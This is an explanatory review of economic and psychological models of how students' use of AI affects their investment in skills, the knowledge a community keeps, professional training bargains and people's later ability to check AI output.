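# Learning When AI Can Do the Work: Student Investment in Skill and the Ability to Oversee AI

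## Skill as an investment, and what a substitute for effort changes

Human capital is the knowledge and skill a person has built up and can use later. Students build much of theirs by doing exercises, essays and programming tasks, and AI systems can now complete all of these with almost no effort or expense for the student. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have therefore begun to ask whether students learn less than is good for them or for society, and whether people who have learned less can still check and correct what AI produces. The economists draw on a theory from the 1960s that treats learning as an investment, and the psychologists draw on experiments about practice and memory, some of them a century old.

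### The investment condition

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, grouped schooling, on-the-job training, medical care and even vitamins as ways of putting resources into people to raise their later income. Becker reasoned that training must have a cost, since otherwise people would demand unlimited amounts of it. The cost includes the trainee's time and effort as well as teachers and equipment, all of which could have been used to produce something today. When a skill is useful to many employers and they compete for workers, a trained worker's wage rises by as much as the worker's productivity. The employer then gains nothing from the training and will not fund it, so trainees pay by accepting lower wages while they learn. Mincer (1962), in *On-the-Job Training*, extended this reasoning by counting learning from experience at work as an investment too.

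Yoram Ben-Porath then worked out how much a person would invest at each age. In the model of Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, people divide their time between earning and producing more skill, and they choose the division that gives the highest present value of lifetime earnings after the costs of learning. Each further unit of skill costs more than the last, because returns to study within any one period diminish. A unit's value is the stream of extra earnings it will bring, marked down for waiting and for forgetting. People invest up to the point where cost and value meet:

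MC(Q) = [w / (r + δ)] × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]

Q is the amount of new skill a person produces at age t, and MC(Q) is the cost of the last unit. On the right, w is what one unit of skill earns per year, r is the interest rate at which the person discounts the future, δ is the yearly rate at which skill decays, T is the retirement age, and e is the base of natural logarithms.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose that a unit of skill earns $100 a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent and skill decays by 3 per cent a year. The unit is then worth about $1,220 to someone with 45 working years ahead and about $690 to someone with ten, which is why the young do most of the learning. If the younger person discounts the future at 10 per cent instead of 5, the value drops to about $770, so impatience can cut investment almost as much as old age does.

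Ben-Porath's model omits two things that matter for students. It leaves out leisure, so nobody in it minds effort. In the basic version, people also can't earn and learn in the same hour.

### Learning by doing

A student who finishes a problem set has the answers and some new skill. Economists call this learning by doing, which Jovanovic (1995) described as improvement "that occurs as a joint product with output". In a 1962 paper on learning by doing, the economist Kenneth Arrow surveyed psychological theories of learning before building a model of economic growth. According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, a later commentary, Arrow concluded from these theories that people learn from solving new problems and not from repeating old ones.

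Psychologists add a distinction between performance and learning. Performance is what a teacher can observe during or right after practice, while learning is the lasting change that lets a person recall the material later and apply it in new settings. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reviewed decades of experiments in which the two did not change together, and sometimes one improved while the other got worse. In one experiment, people practised following a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them and some without. The guided group did better in training and on early tests. Six weeks later the unguided group did better, and the guided group remembered no more than people who had only watched.

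Self-testing produces a similar reversal. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage on the sun or on sea otters and four periods to learn it. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in the first period and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 83 per cent of the passage and the self-testers 71 per cent. After a week, the rereaders recalled 40 per cent and the self-testers 61 per cent, although the rereaders had read it about 14 times and the self-testers between three and four times. The rereaders had also been more confident that they would remember it.

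That misplaced confidence is common. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, 84 per cent of students listed rereading among their preferred ways to study, and only 11 per cent mentioned recalling the material from memory. Students tend to take easy practice as a sign that they are learning, but the conditions that produce the most errors in practice often produce the most lasting knowledge.

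None of these experiments involved AI. They used short texts, word lists and simple movements, so the comparison between the rereaders and a student who reads an AI's solution is only an analogy. It may also not hold, because handing over part of a task frees working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are thinking about, and a student could use the freed capacity on the harder part. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, accept that AI can lighten the load in this way. But they argue that a lighter load does not by itself bring deeper thought, and that a student who hands over too much loses the mental work that fixes knowledge in memory. Experiments are needed to show how much a student can hand over before this happens.

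Students who miss practice may also lose more than the skill it would have built directly. *The Technology of Skill Formation* (Cunha and Heckman, 2007) models childhood as a series of stages. In the model, skill at one stage adds to skill at the next (self-productivity) and makes later teaching more effective (dynamic complementarity). For example, a child who reads well gets more out of a history lesson.

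Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Complementarity*, tested the second property with data from a home-visiting programme that enrolled more than 1,500 children, aged six months to three and a half years, in a poor county of Gansu, China. The children entered at different ages and visitors recorded their skills every week, so the researchers could check whether an earlier start made later lessons more productive. It did for children of low and normal ability, but not for high-ability children, who had generally mastered the material before each level began. The result is weak evidence about university students because the children were so young, but it suggests that how much a learner loses by skipping an exercise depends on how much of the next one they already know.

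### What a substitute for effort changes

A substitute technology produces the output of an effort without the effort, while a complement makes effort more productive. AI can be either, depending on how it is used. A student stuck on one step of a proof who asks for an explanation of that step is using AI as a complement, and learning takes less effort. A student who asks for the whole proof is delegating, which means having AI do a task the student could have worked on. Davies (2026), in *Course design in the age of AI*, calls this option "doing-without-learning".

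Delegation changes the investment condition without making studying harder. Suppose that an assignment takes a student 10 units of effort, that the grade is worth 8 to the student, and that the skill gained is worth 5 in discounted future benefit. Without AI, the student does the work because the combined benefit of 13 exceeds the effort of 10. The grade offsets 8 units of the effort, so the skill only needs to be worth more than 2. If AI can earn the same grade with no effort, the student gets the grade either way, and doing the work is worthwhile only if the skill is worth more than 10. Since it is worth 5, the student delegates.

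The yearly return to the skill, w, may also change. It may fall if employers use AI for the same work, or rise if the skill lets people direct AI or catch its mistakes. In Ben-Porath's model, a lower w need not reduce learning. If learning takes only time, its cost is forgone pay, which falls in step with the reward. But for a student whose main burden is effort, the reward falls while the exercise remains as tiring as before.

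Before AI, teachers could treat a finished essay as fair evidence that its author could write one. Davies notes that once students can delegate a task, the result no longer reveals their ability, and Yan and colleagues complain that research on AI in education often reports better task performance as if it were learning. A safer measure is unaided performance, meaning how well a person does without AI. Unaided tests after a delay deserve more weight than immediate ones, because a test five minutes after study would have ranked Roediger and Karpicke's two methods the wrong way round.

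### Three reasons for learning less

Students who delegate work to AI and learn less may or may not be making a mistake. Underinvestment means learning less than a stated standard requires, and that standard can be the student's own long-run interest or society's. Whether a drop in learning is underinvestment by either standard depends on its cause.

One possible cause of a decline in a skill is that students sensibly shift to other skills. If the skill in the example is worth only 5, to the student and to everyone else, spending 10 units of effort on it would be a waste once AI can do the task. A chemistry student who stops formatting references by hand and spends the time in the laboratory may be better off, even though a test of reference formatting would show a decline.

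The student may also fail to act on the skill's true value, through weak self-control or poor foresight. If the skill is worth 15 over a lifetime, a student who saw this and acted on it would do the work. But resisting an immediate reward for a later one takes effort, called the self-control cost, and AI offers an immediate reward on every assignment. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) point out in *Taking the Easy Way Out* that without this cost, an extra option could not leave a person worse off, because the person could simply decline it. Poor foresight can lead to the same failure even without temptation. The rereaders who expected to remember the most had misjudged what they were learning, and a student who follows an AI's solution with ease could make the same error. Becker suspected that people who invest in their own skills are more impetuous, and so more likely to err, than people who invest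 in machines.

The remaining cause is a learning externality, a benefit of one person's learning that goes to others and that the learner does not count. Suppose the skill is worth 5 to the student and another 10 to other people. Counting only the 5, the student delegates the work, which is the right choice for the student but leaves society worse off. This externality does not arise in Becker's competitive labour market, because the trained worker's wage captures everything the training produces. In practice, wages leave out some benefits. A junior doctor who spots a wrong dose protects a patient who will never know of it, and experienced workers pass on knowledge that no one pays them to teach.

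Students who delegate work to AI underinvest in a skill only if they fail to exercise self-control or foresight, or ignore the skill's benefit to others. Test scores cannot distinguish these two cases from a sensible shift of effort away from the skill, because in all three the student delegates the same assignment and later does equally badly without AI. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence of how much the skill is worth later, and to whom.

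### From learning to oversight

Oversight competence is the ability to audit, evaluate and correct AI output well enough to catch errors that matter. Someone who fixes an AI's spelling but misses a false premise in its argument has little of this competence. MIT Horizon's *Learning and performance in the world of generative AI* gives the usual reason to think it depends on learning, which is that people often need some expertise in a subject to tell whether an AI's essay on it is good, poor or wrong. Practice in judging one's own work may matter too. Yan and colleagues warn that students who rely on AI for essays can also leave it to check their drafts against the assignment's criteria.

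The worry that students' use of AI will weaken human oversight is therefore an argument with three links:

1. Access to AI reduces what students learn.
2. The reduction is underinvestment, by the student's own long-run standard or by society's.
3. Overseeing AI depends on the skill that students have lost or never built.

Each link can fail while the other two hold. Access to AI may increase learning when students use it as a tutor. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports one experiment in which access raised unaided test scores. Students may also learn less, but of something no longer worth the effort. Or checking may be a separate skill that people can acquire without first learning to do the work, much as an editor can find a hole in a plot without being able to write the novel.

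The third link also bears on the second. Suppose a student drops a skill because it has lost its private value, but the skill would have let the student notice a dangerous error in an AI's work. Other people would have benefited from that vigilance without paying for it, so the student's decision creates a learning externality. Its size depends on how much of the ability to check work comes from having done it.

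## Models of the individual student's choice

If a well-informed student has no self-control problem, an extra option cannot make the student worse off. Fudenberg and Levine use this standard result as their benchmark. It holds even for impatient students, as long as their impatience reflects what they really want. It assumes that everything else stays the same, so it could fail if, for example, teachers responded to widespread AI use by giving less credit for homework.

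A fall in learning therefore does not prove that the student made a mistake. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) similarly shows that a workplace decision-maker who fully foresees the loss of skill may still adopt AI. Their "trap" is the narrower case in which the worker ends up with lower lifetime welfare than without AI. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a later paper on organisations, the trap arises when the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than the worker or ignores the worker's return to skill. A student who decides alone and looks far enough ahead meets neither condition. A model in which AI harms such a student needs another assumption, and most models assume weak self-control.

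### Temptation as a cost

Fudenberg and Levine model a junior researcher, but a student faces the same choice. The student has low or high skill, and in each period picks a short project or a long one. A successful short project pays 1 immediately. A successful long project pays Γ, which is more than 1, in the next period. Students with high skill always succeed. Students with low skill succeed with probability pN when they work unaided and with the higher probability pA when they use AI. A student who works unaided for a period can move to high skill in the next, while one who uses AI stays at low skill. The payoff in each period is:

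u = r₀ − α(τ − r₀)² + δr₁

Here r₀ is the expected reward now, r₁ is the expected reward next period, and δ is the discount factor, the weight on next period relative to this one. τ is the largest immediate reward available, regardless of which project the student picks, and α measures how severe the self-control problem is. A long project gives no immediate reward, so choosing it takes self-control, which lowers the student's utility by ατ². AI raises τ from pN to pA because it makes a quick success more likely. This increases the utility loss from choosing a long project, even for a student who never uses AI.

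Suppose pN = 0.4, pA = 0.8 and δ = 0.75, and the long project's reward, discounted to the present, is G = δΓ = 2. The values below are averages per period, with a weight of 0.25 on the current period and 0.75 on all later periods combined.

With no self-control cost (α = 0), an unaided long project is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in the first period. The student is then skilled and earns 2 in every later period, so working is worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.7. Giving every long project to AI is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the student works.

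Now let α = 0.5. Delegating the long project still means passing up a quick success on the short one, so the value of delegating drops to 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.28. Working unaided when AI is available is worth 0.48 in the first period and 1.5 later, since quick successes tempt skilled students too. The average is 1.245, so the student delegates and never gains the skill. Without AI, the temptation in the first period would have been 0.4 instead of 0.8, and working would have been worth 1.305, so AI leaves the student about 2 per cent worse off.

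A weaker temptation can harm the student without changing what they do. At α = 0.25, the student keeps working, but the value of working falls from 1.50 to 1.47 once AI is available.

The result is different for a student who is impatient but not tempted. If α = 0, the discount factor is 0.6 and G is still 2, working is worth 1.52 and delegating is worth 1.6. This student also delegates and stays unskilled, but gains from having AI.

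### Four ways AI changes the choice

The student with α = 0.5 hands the long project to AI and forgoes the skill, which Fudenberg and Levine call "blowing off." They identify three more effects, which appear at other settings. The table applies their formulas to the same success rates of 0.4 and 0.8.

| Effect | Settings | Choice without AI | Choice with AI available | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
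| Blowing off | α = 0.5, G = 2, δ = 0.75 | Long project unaided; becomes skilled | Long project with AI; stays unskilled | 1.31 → 1.28 |
| Discouragement | α = 1.5, G = 2, δ = 0.75 | Long project unaided; becomes skilled | Short project with AI; stays unskilled | 0.89 → 0.80 |
| Reversal | α = 1.2, G = 2, δ = 0.9 | Long project unaided; becomes skilled | Short project unaided; becomes skilled | 0.96 → 0.92 |
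| Encouragement | α = 5, G = 5, δ = 0.95 | Long project unaided; stays unskilled | Short project unaided; becomes skilled | 1.20 → 0.93 |

Under discouragement, the student gives up both the ambitious project and the practice. Reversal is odder, because the student drops the long project without using AI at all. This happens because each extra bit of temptation is harder to resist than the last. Without AI, the effort of self-control lowers the long project's payoff by 0.16α and leaves the short project's unchanged. With AI available, it lowers the long project's payoff by 0.64α and the short project's by 0.16α, so the reduction grows three times as much for the long project. At α = 1.2, the long project's payoff in that period falls from 0.61 to 0.03 when AI is available, and the short project's falls from 0.40 to 0.21.

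If the cost were α(τ − r₀), without the square, AI would add 0.4α to the cost of both projects and their ranking would stay the same. Reversal therefore occurs only if the marginal cost of self-control rises. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2001 model, the cost is proportional, so reversal cannot occur. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Levine's model, reversal does not reduce skill, because any unaided work leads to skill. Reversal can slow learning only if students learn more from long projects than from short ones.

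Encouragement raises skill but leaves the student worse off. Becoming skilled raises the temptation from 0.4 to 1, because a skilled student could have a quick success in every period. In the table's example, a student without AI prefers staying unskilled and doing long projects, worth 1.2 a period, to becoming skilled, giving in to temptation and earning 1. AI raises temptation in the unskilled state to 0.8 and lowers the best payoff from staying there to 0.8. The student now prefers to become skilled, although doing so still earns only 1. Fudenberg and Levine's condition for this effect can hold only if G exceeds 1/pN + 1/pA, which is 3.75 here. The example also requires a self-control problem ten times as severe as the one that produced blowing off, so encouragement is probably rare. But because it is possible, a rise in skill would not prove that AI had made students better off.

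Interviews suggest that some students are tempted to use AI. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), 12 of 13 students in introductory programming valued learning through effort but also felt drawn to AI as a way to reduce it. Seven of the 12 set limits on their use. The other five, mostly new to programming, used AI in ways they thought undermined their learning. Computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) described resolving to avoid AI, going back to it as deadlines approached, and feeling that they had lost control. However, interviews cannot measure a self-control cost, and a student who turns to AI the night before a deadline may just be short of time.

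### A present-biased child

Economists also model weak self-control as present bias, an extra discount on everything that comes after today. A present-biased student plans to study tomorrow, then puts it off again when tomorrow comes. Fudenberg and Levine note that present bias does not produce effects like reversal, in which AI makes temptation harder to resist.

Wei and Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, apply present bias to a schoolchild. The child earns a reward for finished schoolwork, whoever did it, and builds up knowledge (h), discipline (D) and judgement (J). Discipline makes later effort less costly, and judgement is the ability to evaluate claims and detect errors. In slightly simplified notation, the three change from one period to the next as follows:

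- Knowledge: h′ = (1 − d₁)h + m·e + n·s − k₁·x
- Discipline: D′ = (1 − d₂)D + π(g·e − k₂·x)
- Judgement: J′ = (1 − d₃)J + q(v + η·e) − k₃·x

Here e is the child's effort and v is the effort of checking the AI's output. AI use counts as support (s) up to a threshold φ, which is higher when the child works harder and when adults supervise more closely. Past the threshold, the support term drops to zero and the excess (x) reduces all three stocks. The d terms are natural decay. The speed at which discipline forms or erodes, π, falls with age. The remaining letters are positive rates, and m is higher for a child with more discipline and prior knowledge.

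The child stays at or below the threshold as long as

β × δ × (future value lost through one more unit of AI use) ≥ extra reward now from that unit

where β is the weight that present bias leaves on the future. To take invented numbers, suppose the loss is worth 10 next period, δ is 0.95 and the extra reward is 6. With no present bias (β = 1), the left side is 9.5 and the child stays below the threshold. With β = 0.5 it is 4.75, and the child lets AI replace the work. Better AI raises the reward on the right, so it takes less present bias to push a child over.

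Wei and Zhou prove that the loss from replacing a child's work with AI has two parts. The first is the discipline the child fails to build. The second, which they call a cascade, arises because missing knowledge makes later lessons less productive, much as in Cunha and Heckman's model of childhood. A given amount of delegation harms young children most, because their habits are still forming and more of their future schooling depends on the missing knowledge. Wei and Zhou write that the loss is "orders of magnitude larger" at six than at sixteen, but they prove only that it falls with age. Under further conditions, which they acknowledge may not hold, AI access helps closely supervised children and harms the rest, and better AI raises the amount of supervision needed.

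The model depends heavily on the assumption that excess AI use destroys skill a child already has, beyond natural forgetting. The experiments that Wei and Zhou cite found only that passive study builds less than active study, and even the students in Roediger and Karpicke's study who reread the passage remembered part of it a week later. If excess use neither built nor destroyed skill, children who delegated would still fall behind those who did the work, but by less. The judgement equation also includes the untested assumption that checking AI output builds judgement directly, while doing the original work builds it more slowly.

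### When reliance feeds on itself

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop the idea that students plan ahead. Their student simply delegates more whenever AI does better work than the student, and less whenever it does worse. Two equations describe the result:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θ is the student's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, p is the share of tasks that the student delegates, and θₐ is the AI's skill. In the first equation, practice raises skill toward 1, and delegation lowers it at a rate set by Δ. In the second, the squared terms are the average errors of the student and the AI, and κ sets how quickly the student responds to the difference.

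If the share of delegated tasks, p, never changed, skill would settle at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, a student who always delegated 30 per cent of tasks would end up at a skill of 0.54. When the student adjusts the share, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. A tipping point lies between them, where the student's skill equals the AI's, θₐ, and p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

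For an AI with a skill of 0.5, the tipping point is delegating one third of tasks. A student who starts below the AI's skill and delegates more than that ends up with no skill, and one who starts above it and delegates less ends up fully skilled. Other starting points can lead to either outcome, depending on how fast skill and reliance change. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the tipping point drops to 11 per cent of tasks. With better AI, more students therefore end up with no skill, and beginners are most at risk because even light delegation can lead to that outcome.

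A student who starts below the AI's level may do better with AI for a while, but eventually does worse than they would have without it. This prediction depends on the generous assumption that every student eventually reaches perfect skill without AI. If students levelled off below the AI's level, the long-run loss in performance would disappear, but they would still end up less skilled than without AI.

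The tipping point is so far a hypothesis. Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a picture of possible patterns and have not fitted it to real students. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, built a related model in which AI can either strengthen or weaken human reasoning. They point out that existing studies have not established any decline that persists after people stop using AI.

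### If AI use also teaches

Fudenberg and Levine's basic model assumes that using AI never builds skill, as does Davies's model of course design. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI and effort as perfect substitutes and finds that more AI shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards, which follows almost directly from that assumption.

The experiment by Contractor and Reyes contradicts the assumption for at least one kind of task. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and allowed some of them to use AI. Those with access scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Most AI users asked for explanations, and only 9 per cent mainly had AI do the work. This small group wrote better essays with AI, but the advantage was gone a week later when they wrote without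 it. That evidence is weak because the group was tiny and its members chose how to use AI. Students with and without access had the same amount of time, so the experiment does not show what happens when students use AI to finish early.

Even a little learning from AI can change the student's best choice. In the worked example with α = 0, using AI is worth more than the 1.7 from working unaided if each period of AI use brings a chance of becoming skilled above about 11 per cent. The student then uses AI and becomes skilled later, after nine periods on average if the chance is 11 per cent. Fudenberg and Levine give a more extreme case in which AI users become skilled 99 per cent of the time, and using AI is the best choice however patient the student is. When Huang and Vishnoi allowed for learning from delegation, the low outcome rose above zero but stayed below the AI's own skill.

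Skill decay can also lead even a perfectly patient student to delegate. Suppose that a period of unaided work produces high skill only half the time, and that a skilled student has only a 50% chance of staying skilled into the next period. By a formula in Fudenberg and Levine, unaided work in the worked example is then worth at most 1.4, compared with 1.6 for AI.

### What students expect skill to be worth

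Fudenberg and Levine also assume that AI does not help skilled people. Their general model allows a skilled student to use AI but makes it worse than unaided work for success and for keeping the skill, so skilled students never choose it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a study that fits this assumption, in which AI mainly helped less experienced customer-support agents and slightly lowered the quality of the most skilled agents' work. In other jobs, AI may help people more if they know what to ask for and what to reject. Caosun and Aral allow for this by splitting the gain from AI into a part that does not depend on expertise and a part that grows with it.

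The worked example is sensitive to that second part. At α = 0.5, the student only narrowly prefers to delegate. If AI raised a skilled student's payoff on long projects from 2 to 2.05 and left temptation unchanged, working unaided first would be worth slightly more than delegating, so expecting to use AI as an expert can give a student a reason to build skill.

Students may not know these numbers. Suppose a student with no self-control problem believes that skilled people succeed 90 per cent of the time, when they always do. The student values working at 1.55 and delegating at 1.6, and so delegates, although working would have brought 1.7. In the model of Huang and Vishnoi, a student who overrates the AI is likewise more likely to fall to low skill.

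Contractor and Reyes asked students who had used AI how much it had changed their test scores, and asked the other students how much it would have changed theirs. The users' estimates were close to the measured effect, while the non-users' were too high. So experience may correct beliefs about how much AI helps with learning. It is much harder to learn what a skill will earn over a career, because that depends on what AI can do years from now.

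### If AI outperforms the fully skilled

In the basic model of Fudenberg and Levine, AI sometimes fails and skilled people never do. If AI did better than a skilled person, delegating would be the best choice for a student without a self-control problem, however patient. If, in the worked example, an AI-made long project were worth 2.2 and a skilled student's were worth 2, learning the skill would bring nothing that AI does not already provide, so learning less would not be underinvestment by the student's own standard. Similarly, in the feedback model, nearly every student drifts to no skill as the AI's skill approaches 1, but the average error of their delegated work shrinks, from 0.25 with an AI skill of 0.5 to 0.04 with 0.8.

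A skill can keep some value even then, because AI may be unavailable or unable to handle a particular case. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, crash less often than human drivers but call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues model an employer whose AI outperforms the worker whenever it functions. When workers cannot change jobs, the employer keeps them practising only so that they can take over if the AI fails, and has less reason to do so as AI becomes more reliable.

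In the worked example, skill is worth little as a fallback for when AI fails. Without AI, a skilled student earns 2 and an unskilled one 0.8, so skill adds 1.2 in a period when AI fails. If AI fails in one period out of ten, skill adds at most 0.12 a period on average. At a discount factor of 0.75, all later periods together count for three times as much as the first, so the skill is worth at most 0.36. Learning it means giving up 1.4 in a period when AI works, so the student delegates. If AI fails in one period out of a hundred, the skill is worth at most 0.04.

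These sums include only the student's own losses, not the learning externality, which may be far larger when AI fails and nobody present can do the work.

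## Models of the cost to everyone else

A student who gains from delegating an assignment can leave other people worse off if the wage for the skill does not reflect its full value to society. Economists who argue that AI will leave society with too little skill must therefore explain why the wage does not reflect that value. Some point to knowledge that people share for free, and others to beginners who cannot afford their own training or to schools that plan by today's wages. These explanations hold even if everyone has perfect self-control.

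### A shared stock of knowledge

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who need both general and context-specific knowledge to make good decisions. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of how a disease works and context-specific knowledge of the particular patient. The two are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. In the model, context-specific knowledge has no value by itself, since a doctor who has noted every symptom but does not understand the disease cannot treat it.

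People choose how much effort to put into learning, and this effort produces two signals, or pieces of noisy evidence. The private signal tells them about their own case. The public signal adds a little to general knowledge, which the community pools and passes to the next generation. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes one system and also learns something other programmers could use. Because each person's contribution to the pool is tiny, people work only for the private signal, which makes the public signal a learning externality.

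In the simplest case, where general knowledge alone is also worth nothing, the model comes down to three equations:

Payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − Lᵏ/k

Y = Y₀ + λL + A

1/X′ = 1/(X + μnL) + D

X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of a person's knowledge of their own case. G converts precision into the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful. L is learning effort, and k, which is more than 1, sets how steeply the burden of that effort rises. Y₀ is what people know about their case beforehand, and A is the precision of the AI's advice. X′ is the general knowledge that the next generation inherits, n is the size of the group that pools its knowledge, and D is how much the world changes between generations. λ and μ are rates of learning.

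AI appears only in the second equation, as a substitute for effort. Extra precision matters less when Y is already high. Raising Y from 1 to 4, for example, cuts the gain from a little more effort by 89 per cent. People therefore learn less, and the public signal weakens. Old knowledge also loses value as new diseases or technologies appear, so the stock of knowledge shrinks. A smaller stock makes learning about one's own case less rewarding, which reduces effort again.

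The table shows where this process ends for invented settings (Y₀, λ and μ are 1, n is 10, D is 0.1 and k is 2).

| Precision of AI advice | Effort (no AI = 100) | Right about general knowledge | Right about own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 1 | 46 | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| 3 | 11 | 75% | 96% | 72% |
| 6 | 1 | 51% | 99% | 50% |

The first generation to receive advice with a precision of 6 inherits the old stock of general knowledge and is right about both 93 per cent of the time. Later generations inherit less and less, until they do worse than people who never had AI.

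Long-run welfare therefore rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate. Early improvements help most because people know little about their own case. Later improvements add almost nothing to that knowledge, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because less of it remains. In this example, welfare peaks at a precision of about 1.5. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak as long as people start with enough knowledge of their own case. The peak can be at zero precision, which would mean that any AI advice does harm in the long run.

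### When the stock collapses

How far the stock shrinks depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut effort when its reward falls. In the model it equals 1/(k − 1). The table uses an elasticity of 1, so a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by 10 per cent. At that elasticity, the stock can become very small but never reaches zero. It falls to zero only if the elasticity is above 4, at which point the same fall in reward would reduce effort by more than a third.

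To see where the 4 comes from, suppose general knowledge is already very scarce and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it drops to a quarter. The reward for effort, which depends on the square root of the stock, drops to 71 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls by half, which is still more than enough, and the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking. If the elasticity is 4, effort falls to a quarter, exactly matching the drop in the effort needed.

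With an elasticity above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a threshold of accuracy, a community keeps most of its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount it needs at the start. Above the threshold, every community ends with no general knowledge, and excellent advice on individual cases becomes worthless. Pooling knowledge more widely raises the threshold slowly. At an elasticity of 5, once the pool is large, making it ten times larger raises the threshold by only about 0.9 units of precision.

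Nobody has shown that real learners are this responsive. The critical value of 4 follows from the model's assumptions about errors and change, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the elasticity in any occupation. They note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic. So collapse is less likely where rules require people to learn, though AI can still reduce the stock of knowledge.

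The model also supports making AI's advice deliberately less precise. A regulator could add random noise to the recommendations, which would restore some of the reward for learning. When the elasticity is above 4, the best such policy may block the advice until the stock recovers, then cap the advice's precision at the level that maximises long-run welfare. But Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, so temporary losses count for nothing, including those of patients who receive worse advice during the block.

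In the model, better pooling of what people learn raises welfare without making anyone's advice worse. Similarly, Fetzer argues in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that public institutions should reward people who verify claims, because markets reward private prediction and pay too little for validation and replication.

### What the model leaves out

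The model fits working professionals better than students. A student who solves a textbook problem adds nothing to what the world knows, and the model lets people use general knowledge without studying it first. Students would affect the stock of general knowledge only later, if those who skipped practice contributed less in their careers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies in which AI use reduced individual learning, but their evidence of harm to collective knowledge concerns what people share. For example, activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell as people took their questions to AI. This shows that programmers publish fewer answers, but they may know as much as before.

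Another assumption is that AI discovers no general knowledge. This is wrong in fields such as formal proof, where a computer can check the answers and AI already produces new results. To allow for this, Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady inflow of synthetic data, meaning knowledge that AI generates without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero. More accurate advice still lowers it, but a larger inflow raises it, so the total effect of better AI depends on whether accuracy or the inflow grows faster. Similarly, if AI helps people pool their knowledge, the total effect depends on how fast that help grows relative to accuracy. In the model, the stock eventually disappears only if the help grows slowly enough as AI improves.

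People may also keep learning for reasons that AI does not affect. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Real communities have older experts who teach and maintain knowledge because they care about their successors or their reputation. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers who, in one theory of human evolution, helped children survive. Even a small group of such people would keep the public signal above zero.

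This objection rules out complete collapse, for the same mathematical reason that synthetic data does. It does not rule out a decline, because younger people would still learn less as AI improved. It also relies on a continuing supply of experts. Today's experienced doctors and engineers learned their work when people had to do it themselves, and whether others will replace them depends on who trains the next generation.

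### Paying for training with menial work

In Becker's theory, trainees pay for general training by accepting lower wages. But the training may cost more than a beginner's whole wage, and beginners with no savings cannot easily borrow, because a lender cannot seize a skill. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes how professional firms fund the training instead. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, and this income pays for the associate's training, but AI can now do the review.

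*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) works out which bargain earns a firm the most when the novice has no cash and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. The firm therefore first teaches the novice enough, for free, to produce about 37 per cent (1/e) of a fully trained worker's output. The novice then works in exchange for the rest of the training, which the firm provides gradually. As Rayo told the business school magazine Kellogg Insight, the master shares secrets "at a rate just fast enough to keep you from abandoning them".

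A simplified calculation shows where 1/e comes from. Suppose training lasts T years and the firm and the novice both discount the future at a yearly rate r. The novice will stay only if finishing the training is worth at least as much as leaving now, so their output at the start can be at most e^(−rT) of full output. It then grows at the rate r. This growth offsets discounting, so each year of the novice's work is worth the same to the firm, and the total is worth T × e^(−rT) years of full output. Longer training gives the firm more years of work but less output in each. The total is highest when T = 1/r, in which case the novice starts at 1/e of full output.

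In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) add AI to this bargain. They define the expertise leverage ratio as the output of a fully trained worker divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. An earlier version divides by AI's output on its own, which is nearly the same. If the ratio is above e, the usual starting point of 1/e is already above AI's level, so AI leaves the length of training unchanged and the firm earns at least as much from it as before. If the ratio is below e, the firm can no longer sell the novice the knowledge that AI supplies. It has to bring the novice up to AI's level at the outset, and has less left to teach in return for labour.

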